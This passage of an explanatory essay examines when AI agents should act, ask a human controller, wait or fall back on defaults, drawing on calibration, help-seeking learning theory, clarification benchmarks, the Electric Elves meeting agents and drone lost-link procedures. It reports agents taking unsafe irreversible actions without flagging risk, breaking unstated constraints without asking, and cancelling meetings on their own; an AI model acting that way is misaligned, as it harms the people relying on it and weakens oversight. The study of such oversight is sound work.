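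The number can serve as p only if the agent is calibrated, so that, for example, about 98 per cent of the actions to which it assigns 98 per cent turn out to be right. Even small calibration errors can do a lot of harm when mistakes are serious. Suppose the overnight agent reports 99.9 per cent when the true figure is 98. It has underestimated its chance of error by a factor of twenty. In the example with an attentive controller, it would calculate that asking was not worthwhile and overwrite the folder, losing 6 in expected value each time.

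Such an error is also hard to detect from experience. An agent that is right 98 per cent of the time has about a 13 per cent chance of completing 100 actions without a mistake, and someone who watched such a run could easily conclude that the agent never fails.

An agent can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which actions to ask about. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that research on metacognition separates the confidence someone expresses from the ability to tell their own right judgments from their wrong ones. An agent that performs 1,000 actions, gets 20 wrong, and reports 98 per cent confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. But its reports give no reason to check one action rather than another, so it must ask about all of them or none.

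A second agent makes the same 20 errors but can tell which actions are riskier. It estimates a 99.9 per cent chance of being right for 800 actions and 90.4 per cent for the other 200, and both estimates are accurate. With the earlier values and an attentive controller, the first agent does best by asking about all 1,000 actions, for a total of about 7,800. The second does best by acting on the 800 and asking about the 200, which raises the total to about 8,500 and gives the controller a fifth as many requests to read.

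The advantage is much greater when the controller is inattentive. The first agent then does best by acting every time, for a total of 1,800. The second can act on the 800 and leave the 200 alone, for a total of about 7,700. An agent that knows which of its actions are doubtful can therefore make up for much of a controller's inattention, though it leaves some work undone.

Even a well-calibrated agent can estimate only the chance of errors it considers. The agent that wrote the cleanup script for the developer's test copy may have considered whether the script would run properly, but not whether a folder was really a link to the live files. If so, that possibility had no effect on its confidence, and asking how sure it was would not have helped.

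*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) suggests that agents often fail to recognize the risks of their actions. Agents in the study acknowledged no risk in 97 per cent of the unsafe actions they took, and 75 per cent of those actions were irreversible. An agent may have internal signs of doubt that it doesn't write down, but a system that relies on the agent's stated concerns to decide when to ask would have missed nearly all of these actions.

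Noticing a mistake afterwards did not help the agents much either. In software engineering, they recovered from their first mistake 76 per cent of the time whether or not they had noticed it. In tasks that involved operating a computer, they recovered 18 per cent of the time when they had noticed and 16 per cent when they had not. A language model judged whether an agent had noticed, so some of these labels may be wrong. The study also found that 23 per cent of its 2,518 runs failed without any single decisive mistake, so asking one question at the right moment would not have rescued them.

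An agent may not notice when it is about to make a mistake, so a designer can require it to ask before certain actions, however confident it is. The overnight agent, for example, might have to ask before it deletes anything outside the folder it is copying. It would then ask about harmless deletions too, which would add to approval fatigue. The designer could also have the agent ask when a situation is unfamiliar, even if it sees nothing wrong.

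### Asking for help when a mistake is irreversible

A learning program usually improves by trying things and seeing what happens. That works if it can make up for a bad choice later, but a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that must learn without making an irreparable mistake, which they call a catastrophe however small its scale.

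At each step the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or queries a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Multiplying these probabilities gives the agent's chance of getting through the whole run:

chance of no catastrophe = (chance at step 1) × (chance at step 2) × … × (chance at step T)

Because the chances multiply across steps, an agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it throughout 1,000 steps. Learning theory normally requires only that the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero, which would allow an agent to cause one catastrophe and then make no mistakes for a very long time. Plaut and colleagues require the total shortfall, compared with the mentor, to shrink towards zero. They also require the share of steps on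 which the agent queries the mentor to fall towards zero as the run gets longer.

The first result is that, in general, an agent cannot avoid catastrophe unless it keeps asking its mentor for help. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions. In each region, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one region doesn't help the agent choose in another. If there are many more regions than queries, the agent has to guess in most of them, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up until catastrophe is almost certain. This holds even if the mentor always acts safely.

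The agent can escape the dilemma if the world is more regular than that. Plaut and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first, which they call local generalisation, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, replacing the mentor's action for this situation with her action for another changes safety by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The second is that the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn when mistakes are recoverable.

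The algorithm designed for these assumptions has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following and uses those weights to choose an action. At random times, it also asks her what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that predicted her answer wrongly. The second part checks whether the situation is close to an earlier one in which she chose that action. If it is, the agent acts. Otherwise, it asks her.

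The weighting limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. Together they bring the agent's total risk close to the mentor's. The agent asks less often over time because each answer also applies to similar situations. Once the employee has resolved a conflict between two folders of invoices, the agent can handle similar conflicts on its own. When it reaches the contracts, no earlier case is similar enough, so it asks again, even if it isn't particularly uncertain about them.

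Under the guarantee, the total risk is smaller for agents that start with a longer run ahead of them, because the algorithm gives them a stricter standard of familiarity from the beginning. The total risk does not fall during a run, since risk can only accumulate.

An agent can easily avoid catastrophe if it never does anything useful, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in a world where an action can permanently close off better options. In the paper's example, one of two untried actions leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. An agent choosing alone cannot tell which is which beforehand, however cautious or clever it is. With a mentor, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks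 for help falls towards zero, as before.

"Falls towards zero" can be very slow. In the 2025 result, the bound on the number of queries grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, a million steps would take about 32,000 queries if one feature were enough, and more than 500,000 if ten were needed. More features leave room for many more kinds of situation, and the agent has to ask about each. The paper suggests that starting the agent with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number considerably, and its authors say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

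The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, which nobody yet knows how to do. A detector that could not tell a link from a folder would have classified the developer's test copy as familiar, and the cleanup script would have run. In that sense, the method moves the agent's blind spots from its estimate of p to its measure of similarity.

The mentor is also idealised. She need not be perfect, but she is assumed to follow the same policy on her thousandth query as on her first, and the agent becomes only about as safe as she is. A tired employee who approves whatever appears on her screen would teach the agent to do the same. Mirsky and colleagues make the related point that, in practical systems, passing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

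### Whether language-model agents ask

A mentor who shows the agent what to do, or a controller who answers a clarifying question, gives it more information than a yes or no, and that can make a large difference. Suppose the overnight agent can't tell which of two folders the employee wants to keep, so p is 0.5. With the earlier values and a loss of 400, picking one at random and asking an attentive controller to approve it is worth −16.1, much worse than doing nothing. Asking "which one do you want?" is worth 4.9 if she answers correctly 99 times in 100.

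*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents ask such questions. The researchers prepared seven versions of each of 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs. One gave complete instructions. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. For instance, a file-counting task might specify the input file but not what to produce from it.

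They ran five models from the DeepSeek, GPT-5.6 and GLM families in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with text and tools). They made three attempts at each combination, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and met every constraint in the complete version, including those it had not been told.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept the constraints | Did both | Estimated gain from answering the agent's questions |
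|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | none needed |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | +6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | +24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | +6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | +9.6 points |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | +3.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | +3.2 points |

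When the goal was unclear, agents usually failed to finish, and some stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, they finished about as often as usual but broke the rules along the way. The zero in the last row is partly due to the scoring, since agents can't deliberately obey a rule that nobody has stated. But they could have asked what they were allowed to do, and they rarely did. Every run with missing constraints failed, so the estimated gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about one run in 25. The same calculation gives about three runs in ten for missing goals.

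This pattern is worrying. The agents seem to ask when they can't see how to continue. Under the act-or-ask rule, they should also ask when they can easily continue but might do serious harm. Overwriting the contracts is one such case, because it removes the obstacle and lets the agent finish the job.

The estimated gains need some caution because nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete instructions. This assumes that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent uses it as well as if it had been there from the start.

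The two GPT-5.6 models succeeded most often when the instructions were complete, but came last of the five models on average when they were incomplete. How often agents asked also depended on the harness. With incomplete instructions, they asked in 26.6 per cent of runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with between 8.5 and 10.7 per cent in the other three. A developer may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks by changing the harness, without retraining the model.

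Asking more questions is not always better. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks and gives the agent a simulated user who can supply it. Among trials where agents asked at least one question, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of its trials, and Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31 per cent of theirs. The most common fault across all models was packing several questions into one. The share of trials with too little clarification rose from 26 to 48 per cent when the task failed. Another language model classified these faults, and a task's failure may have influenced how it judged the questions. Although the simulated user had instructions to clear up any ambiguity, agents did not perform as well as they did with the complete task.

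*Asking What Matters* (2026) helps explain why extra questions can do harm. It examines 700 software tasks with incomplete descriptions, estimates how strongly each kind of missing information is associated with success, and looks at which questions a simulated user can answer. Extra questions waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant or unusable answers, which can cancel out the gains from useful ones. The c in the inequality should therefore include harm to the agent's own work as well as the controller's time.

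With some methods, the agent asks the user only after an action fails. In the opening example of *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent asks for the missing details after its first tool call fails. This saves questions when a failed attempt does no harm, as with a search that returns nothing. It doesn't prevent the contracts problem, because a command to overwrite the wrong folder succeeds, so there is no failure to prompt a question.

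Telling a model to ask when it is unsure does not seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted this way either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. They propose a training method with two rewards. One teaches the model how to ask, by measuring how much more likely the correct answer becomes once the user has replied. The other teaches it when to ask, by rewarding or penalising it according to whether the query was ambiguous.

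*AM-Bench* tested models without any such training, so it can't show how much training would improve them. The second reward depends on whether a query is ambiguous, but not on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A model could therefore earn the full reward by asking about an ambiguous file name as readily as about an ambiguous order to delete a folder. To learn the act-or-ask rule, a model would also need training examples that are equally ambiguous but have different stakes.

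## What the agent does when the controller does not answer in time

LookOut asked its questions while the user was sitting at her computer, so Horvitz did not have to plan for late or missing answers. Other controllers may be asleep, driving or in a meeting, and may answer in a minute, in an hour or never. Harm can build up while the agent waits. Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000, when they let software agents manage their meetings.

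### The first Electric Elves

The project, Electric Elves, gave each member of the group an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user's location through a handheld computer with GPS, moved meetings when the user was running late, ordered lunch, and could volunteer the user to give a research talk. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) recall in *Electric Elves* that the project was meant to study how software agents coordinate with one another. They did not expect that deciding how much Friday should do on its own would also become a research problem.

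The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts, such as where the user was and how many people were attending. It then asked the user what to do, and whether it should decide such cases alone in future. From the answers it built two decision trees (branching series of questions that end in a conclusion), one to choose an action and one to choose whether to ask first. In *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000) describe a two-week trial with five people. One user's Friday stopped making errors after ten meetings, and he gave it full autonomy. Another user handled each meeting differently, so his Friday kept guessing wrong, and he gave it no autonomy.

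The trees determined whether Friday asked, but not what it did if no answer came. It waited indefinitely while the other attendees wasted time in the meeting room. The researchers then changed Friday to act on its own if the user did not reply within five minutes. This helped, but *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that the new version still failed badly once it was running around the clock.

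Tambe's agent, Friday, cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from the examples it had learned from, not because of the time limit. A decision tree of this kind predicts what the user would choose, but doesn't account for how much worse it is to cancel on a director by mistake than on a colleague.

The time limit did cause trouble for Pynadath, whose Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. It also contributed to Tambe's Friday volunteering him for a talk he did not want to give. In both cases the rule returned the decision to an agent no better able to make it than before. Friday could have postponed the meeting to give the user longer to reply.

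Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, and each delay did little harm by itself. But the delays added up to about four hours, during which nobody could safely start anything else. One long postponement would have caused less trouble, but Friday would have had to plan more than one step ahead to choose it.

### Strategies with more than one step

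A transfer of control passes a particular decision from the agent to the controller, or back. Scerri and colleagues proposed that agents plan several transfers in advance. In their transfer-of-control strategy, each step either gives someone the decision or changes related arrangements, for example by rescheduling a meeting. The agent works through the steps until the person or agent who currently holds the decision makes it.

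In their notation, H stands for the human controller, A for the agent, and a number in brackets for the longest time, in minutes, that the party before it keeps the decision. H(5)A means the agent asks, waits up to five minutes, and decides for itself if no reply comes. H alone means it waits indefinitely. D stands for a change of schedule that buys time, so HDHA means the agent asks, postpones the meeting if no reply comes, gives the user more time to answer, and finally decides for itself. In cases where Friday had learned to ask, its first version followed H and its second followed H(5)A.

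Choosing between strategies requires four inputs. The first is the quality of each party's decision, which combines the chance of getting it right with the harm of getting it wrong. The second is the probability that the controller has replied by a given time. The third is the loss from delaying the decision, which normally grows until some deadline and then stops growing. The fourth is the effect of each change of schedule, both the harm it does and the time it gains.

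In the act-or-ask calculation, a single number, c, covered both attention and delay. Delay should be treated separately because it can vary so much. Users of Electric Elves took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their office computers, an hour on a handheld, and two days when the question was whether they would give a talk. Scerri and colleagues also assumed that Friday was about as good as its user at some decisions, while the user was ten times better at others. By their calculations, H(5)A does well in the first case and very badly in the second, which would explain why the five-minute limit helped overall but still led to such bad mistakes.

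### How long to wait

Let QH be the quality of the controller's decision, QA the quality of the agent's, and W(t) the wait cost after t minutes, starting from zero. P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, which means that the area under P between two times is the chance of a reply between them. S(T) is the chance that no reply has come by time T. The expected values of the three basic strategies are then:

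acting at once = QA

waiting indefinitely = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [QH − W(t)] dt

waiting until T, then acting = ∫₀^T P(t) × [QH − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [QA − W(T)]

The integrals sum the value of getting the reply at each moment it might come, weighted by the probability that it comes then. The last term covers the cases where no reply comes within T minutes and the agent has to decide for itself.

Suppose that replies arrive at a constant rate of λ per minute, so that the average reply takes 1/λ minutes. P(t) is then λe^(−λt), and S(T) is e^(−λT). To find the best T, we differentiate the third expression with respect to T, which gives

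e^(−λT) × [λ(QH − QA) − W′(T)]

where W′(T) is how fast the wait cost is rising at time T. This is zero when

W′(T) = λ(QH − QA)

The left-hand side is the wait cost of one more minute. The right-hand side is the agent's expected gain from waiting that minute, which is the chance that a reply arrives in it times the improvement a reply would bring. If the wait cost is accelerating, the agent should wait until the two sides are equal and then act.

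For example, let λ be 0.1, so replies take ten minutes on average. Suppose the controller's decision is worth 6 and the agent's 2, a gap of 4, and the loss from waiting, W(t), is 0.01t². At time T, this loss rises at 0.02T per minute. Setting that rate equal to 0.1 × 4 gives a T of 20 minutes. The table compares this with other choices, and with a controller who takes an hour on average, as users did on their handhelds.

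| Strategy | Replies take 10 minutes on average | Replies take 60 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once (A) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wait up to 5 minutes, then act (H(5)A) | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Wait up to 20 minutes, then act (H(20)A) | 4.3 | −0.1 |
| Wait indefinitely (H) | 4.0 | −66 |

Waiting indefinitely for the quicker controller is nearly as good as the best strategy, because she usually replies before the delay does much harm. Doing the same with the slower controller is much worse, and the best time to wait for her is only 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The agent should give up on her sooner because each minute of waiting for her is less likely to produce an answer.

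How long the agent should wait also depends on how carefully the employee answers. In the contracts example, an attentive employee's decision was worth about 7 more than the agent's before counting the cost of asking, and an inattentive employee's only about 0.9 more. With the same λ and W, an agent that has already asked should wait 35 minutes for the attentive employee but less than five minutes for the inattentive one.

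If the wait cost is linear, each minute adds the same amount to it. The expected gain from waiting another minute is also constant, so comparing the two always gives the same result. With λ at 0.1 and a gap of 4, the agent should act at once if a minute adds more than 0.4 to the wait cost, and never take the decision back if it adds less. Scerri and colleagues conclude more generally that when replies come at a constant rate and the wait cost does not accelerate, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should leave it with the controller, however large the total cost becomes.

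That conclusion depends heavily on the constant rate, which implies that a controller who has left a message unanswered for three hours is as likely to answer in the next minute as she was at the start. Scerri and colleagues found this a reasonable approximation for people moving around an office. But a long silence often means the controller has not seen the message, and then the chance of a reply falls as time passes. In that case, the agent may eventually have to take over even when the wait cost is linear.

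The rate at which the controller answers can also rise. When the overnight agent asks about the contracts at two, the employee is unlikely to answer in the next minute, so an agent that compared waiting with acting one minute at a time would stop waiting. But she will probably see the message at seven. The agent therefore has to use the full expressions instead of the shortcut, and compare the total value of waiting until after seven with the value of acting now.

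### Buying time

Besides waiting or acting, an agent may be able to reduce the harm that waiting does. If the agent Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes, the other attendees don't have to sit idle in the room. Scerri and colleagues model this by setting the clock in the wait-cost function back by 15 minutes and adding a fixed penalty for the inconvenience.

Suppose the quicker controller in the table has not replied after 20 minutes. The agent was about to act, but it can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes instead. The wait cost then rises only as fast as it did at the five-minute mark, and the agent can wait another 15 minutes before it has to act. The extra wait is worth about 1.4 on average, so postponing is worthwhile if the other attendees lose less than that.

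Postponing is most useful when the controller is fairly likely to reply, but not promptly. It gains little when she would have replied quickly anyway or is unlikely to reply even with the extra time.

An agent may need to delay more than once to give the controller time to answer. Scerri and colleagues prove that for any number of delays, there are circumstances in which that number is optimal. In practice, each postponement of a meeting annoys people more than the one before, so another soon isn't worth it.

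Postponing a decision can be much less disruptive when no one else is waiting. The overnight agent could put the contracts folder at the end of its list and copy everything else first. The unanswered question would then delay almost no work before morning.

### Computing the strategy

The expressions above assume the controller's reply rate is known and follows a simple pattern. But users of Electric Elves walked between offices, went home and got stuck in traffic, so the best strategy could change several times before a meeting. Scerri and colleagues therefore had Friday compute its strategy using a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a choice made over several steps. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each step. "Markov" means these probabilities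 depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened before.

For a meeting, the state included the time, the user's location, whether the user had replied, and how the meeting had already been rescheduled. Each meeting had about 2,800 states, mostly because the researchers divided time finely. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce that the user would or would not attend. The rewards covered the value of the meeting with and without the user, the time other people spent waiting, the trouble of rescheduling, and a penalty for contacting the user, which was higher by mobile phone than on an office computer. The penalties ruled out a fourth postponement.

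An algorithm called value iteration then found the best action for every state. It gives each state a provisional value and repeatedly revises it using the values of the states that could come next, until the values settle. The result is a policy, which lists what to do in each state. In one policy, Friday first asks its user, waits if there is no answer, and may then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, depending on how the situation develops.

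Scerri and colleagues also used the simpler model to calculate what each strategy was worth if the user stayed in one place:

| Situation | Act (A) | Wait indefinitely (H) | Ask, then act (HA) | Ask, postpone, then act (HDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
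| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses in the third column are far larger than any office meeting could cause, because the researchers assumed that wait costs grow exponentially, partly to keep the mathematics simple. The order of the strategies is more informative than the size of the losses. Asking first is far better than acting at once when the user is nearby and the meeting is small, but it adds nothing when the user is away and many people are waiting.

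The policies Friday followed matched these predictions closely, although they often began with extra postponements. Both calculations used the researchers' own estimates of costs and reply times, so the match shows that the program implemented the theory correctly, not that the estimates were right.

### Seven months in use

About ten people used the system between June and December 2000. Their agents ran day and night and monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed or cancelled, and for most of them Friday made at least half of those changes without asking. Friday also ran auctions to choose speakers for the group's research meetings. It picked the speaker in five of seven auctions, and a person stepped in for the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

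Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the earlier disasters after the Markov decision process replaced the decision trees. The remaining errors were typically small, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the developers were among the users, and they set the penalties knowing which failures they had to prevent. A limit of three postponements is enough by itself to prevent a meeting from being moved 50 times. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that users' feedback was too subjective to show whether Friday made the best available decisions.

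The users adapted to Friday as well. Some arrived a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and moved the meeting. Some disliked having their location tracked and posted on a web page. The reward function did not include these drawbacks of delegating to an agent.

The same strategy was best for every auction because the meetings were similar from week to week and bids came in at a fairly regular pace. The researchers replaced the Markov decision process with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then decided. On records of three past auctions, the short program closed the bidding at nearly the same times as the original. A fixed time limit can therefore work well when reply times and stakes hardly vary, which was not the case with ordinary meetings.

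To see whether longer strategies would be useful elsewhere, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers with different abilities and reply times. The best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70 per cent of cases. When wait costs rose very slowly, the agent usually did best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When they rose fast, it gave that party a brief chance to decide and then acted. The longer strategies were mostly useful between these extremes. The simulations assumed that wait costs rise exponentially, so the 70 per cent figure may not hold for jobs in which the harm from delay grows at a steadier rate.

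### When an agent asks least

Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for rescheduling, recomputed the policy, and counted the states in which Friday would ask. That number rose at first and then fell, so Friday had the least autonomy when the penalty was in the middle of the range.

When rescheduling would do very little harm, Friday can postpone without asking, even if the delay proves needless. If it would do great harm, Friday clearly should not reschedule, so it again has little reason to ask. The user's input is most useful between these extremes, where the choice is close.

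The same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the penalty for keeping other people waiting, but for a different reason. When the penalty was low, Friday's own decisions were good enough. When it was high, its decisions were poor, but Friday made them anyway because it could not risk a slow reply. A manager who tells an agent that delays are extremely harmful, hoping to make it more careful, may therefore get an agent that consults her less. These experiments counted states in a policy, not how often each state came up, so they do not show how many questions a user would receive.

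Slow replies had a similar effect. As the average reply time increased, the number of states in which Friday asked dropped sharply at some point, and with slow enough replies it made every decision itself. This follows from the calculation, but it means a controller can lose control of an agent just by being too busy to reply quickly.

### Limits set by the user

The costs in a policy are hard for a user to inspect or correct. Few people could say how many points an hour of their colleagues' time is worth, but many know that they never want a meeting at noon. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users forbid or require particular states and actions. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. If the other attendees had already heard whether the user was coming, he could also require Friday to ask him five minutes before the meeting.

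A prohibition affects earlier decisions too. Friday must avoid any action that might lead to a forbidden state, and any state in which every action is forbidden. The algorithm satisfies prohibitions first, then requirements, and only then looks for the highest expected value. Scerri and colleagues prove that a policy this method marks as safe has no chance of breaking a prohibition. The proof assumes that the model of the world is correct, so it does not cover events the model leaves out.

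The researchers combined all their users' limits, ten in total, and applied them to a single meeting. This eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut the time needed to compute a policy by 28 per cent. The limits still left many choices open, and no single user had been willing or able to supply all ten. Such rules can rule out the actions a user most wants to prevent, but the agent still needs a way to choose among the rest, and requiring it to ask doesn't ensure that anybody answers.

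### Strategies for language-model agents

*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applied transfer-of-control strategies, earlier used in an office, to large groups of uncrewed aircraft with only a few human supervisors. A small program carried each open decision around the group until it obtained a person's input or made the decision itself.

Mirsky and colleagues now propose using these strategies to govern when a language-model agent acts, asks for information, seeks authorisation or returns control. One of their examples resembles Friday: a calendar assistant that may move a routine appointment but should not cancel an important meeting. The older models would need several additions. Friday's actions had predictable effects, but a language-model agent may be unable to predict what a command will do or whether anyone can undo it. It also needs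 to keep track of its permissions and whether a person is available. Mirsky and colleagues want users to be able to restrict which tools and resources an agent may use without spelling out each action. They set out a research programme and do not report a trial with such agents.

Friday's model also assumed that a user who replied was always right, which is hard to accept after Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A lower catch rate reduces QH, so the agent should not wait as long for a reply. When the time runs out, it should still skip any action with a negative expected value.

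Many current agents probably have time to wait for an answer. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 66 per cent of the deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and that 15 of the 20 systems studied in detail could run in the background. Some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. These figures measure how long people will wait for an agent, not how quickly they answer its questions, but they suggest that in many jobs a decision could wait a while without much harm. Voice agents are an exception because they have to keep up with a conversation.

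A sensible strategy would be for the agent to put the contracts folder at the end of the list, send the employee a question, and carry on copying. If she hasn't answered by half past seven, the agent keeps both versions under different names, which she can easily reverse. The agent needs only a rough estimate of her reply time. The plan works even if the message never reaches her, because nothing irreversible depends on her answer.

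The reply time is harder to estimate when several agents share a controller. Scerri and colleagues considered one decision at a time, but noted that a user given many decisions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. As with the catch rate, an estimate of λ from a quiet week will be too high for a busy one.

A late answer can also cause trouble. Suppose the employee replies "overwrite the new folder" at twenty to eight, ten minutes after the agent has kept both. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the software running an agent record the agent's unfinished commitments alongside the state of the work. With this record, the agent could tell that her answer refers to a decision it has already made, and check whether anyone has edited the folder since then.

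## How an agent acts when no instruction can reach it

Friday, the meeting agent, always had some chance of hearing from its user. A Mars rover cannot receive instructions while the Sun is between it and Earth, and neither can a drone while an enemy is jamming its radio link. When no reply can come, waiting has the usual drawbacks and no benefit. The agent then needs a default action, which its designer or controller has set for times when no instruction reaches it.

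An agent that no instruction can reach can follow one of four broad policies. It can stop or return to a safe state, carry on with the last plan its controller approved, do what it thinks she would tell it to do, or use its own judgement within limits she fixed beforehand. Real systems often mix these policies. For example, a drone may follow its flight plan for a few minutes after losing contact and then turn back.

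### Stopping, and why it is not always safe

Stopping requires the least judgement from the agent, but it works only if the agent has a safe state it can reach without help and can reliably tell when contact is lost.

Drone operators meet these requirements with a lost-link procedure, which they load before take-off. Typically the aircraft climbs to a set height, flies to a chosen point, circles while it tries to reconnect, and lands if it cannot. Air traffic controllers who know the procedure can keep other aircraft out of the way. But the procedure is software, and it can fail along with the link. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone called Fire Scout lost contact during a test flight in Maryland and did not follow its procedure. It flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault.

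A procedure that works as designed can still do harm if the designer's "safe state" isn't safe where the agent is. A drone that returns to its take-off point will come down in the sea if it took off from a moving boat. In August 2023 about ten driverless taxis belonging to the company Cruise stopped in the streets of San Francisco and blocked traffic. Cruise said a music festival had overloaded the wireless network its cars used. A stationary car is safe for its passengers in most places, but it may block an ambulance. Stopping halfway can also be the worst choice for a software agent, for instance if it has switched off an old database and not yet switched on the new one.

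The act-or-ask calculation valued doing nothing at 0. If stopping itself loses an amount s, an agent that cannot ask should act when

p > (L − s) ÷ (L + G)

Suppose, as before, that a right action gains 10 and a wrong one loses 400. If stopping loses nothing, the agent needs to be 97.6 per cent sure that an action is right before taking it. If stopping loses 100, it needs to be only 73 per cent sure. If stopping loses as much as a wrong action, it should act however unsure it is.

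Another weakness of stopping by default is that an adversary can trigger it by cutting the link. If a drone lands whenever it loses contact, someone with a jammer can make it land.

If the rest of the job does not depend on the doubtful step, as with the contracts folder, the agent can avoid most of these problems by stopping only that step.

### Carrying on with the approved plan

About every two years, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and NASA stops sending commands to its spacecraft there for roughly two weeks. The gas around the Sun could corrupt a command, which may be worse than sending none. Before the pause, engineers send the rovers a list of simple tasks, such as recording the weather.

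Having the agent follow a plan written before contact ends suits a controller who knows when that will happen. The plan must cover the whole period without contact, and the surroundings must change little enough that the plan still makes sense at the end. This policy also lets everyone else predict what the agent will do.

The policy fails when the plan stops fitting the situation and the agent has no way to notice, so a plan is safer to follow if it includes conditions for abandoning it. In April 2005 the rover Opportunity was following a planned drive when its wheels began to slip in a ripple of soft sand. It kept turning them, as the plan required, and dug itself in. Engineers needed more than five weeks to free it, and then had it check for slippage as it drove.

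With weapons, an outdated plan can kill people. US policy on autonomy in weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. An earlier edition included a rule on lost links for semi-autonomous weapons mounted on uncrewed platforms. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that a human operator has selected. If communications failed or degraded, such a weapon was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule let the weapon finish an attack on a chosen target, even if a school bus had since stopped beside it, but not attack a new one.

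That rule did not cover autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the revised directive defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If such a weapon loses its link to the operator, it can still attack, and the operator can no longer call it off. The directive does not require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief that Horowitz corrects in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The Pentagon is aware of the risk of a lost link, since Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revised directive still lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure.

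The text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The president signed it on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the update was due by 3 September 2026. No new edition appears to have come out by early October.

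### Acting on the controller's purpose

Armies have long had to plan for times when commanders cannot reach their subordinates. Under mission command, which the Prussian army developed in the nineteenth century and the US Army now teaches, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide most of the method. If the orders no longer fit the situation and there is no time to ask, subordinates should do whatever serves the stated purpose.

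Before the battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Nelson expected smoke to hide his signal flags. He told his captains that if they could not see or understand a signal, they could not go far wrong by placing their ships alongside an enemy's. He had already given them the general plan, and this instruction gave them a default action that served it.

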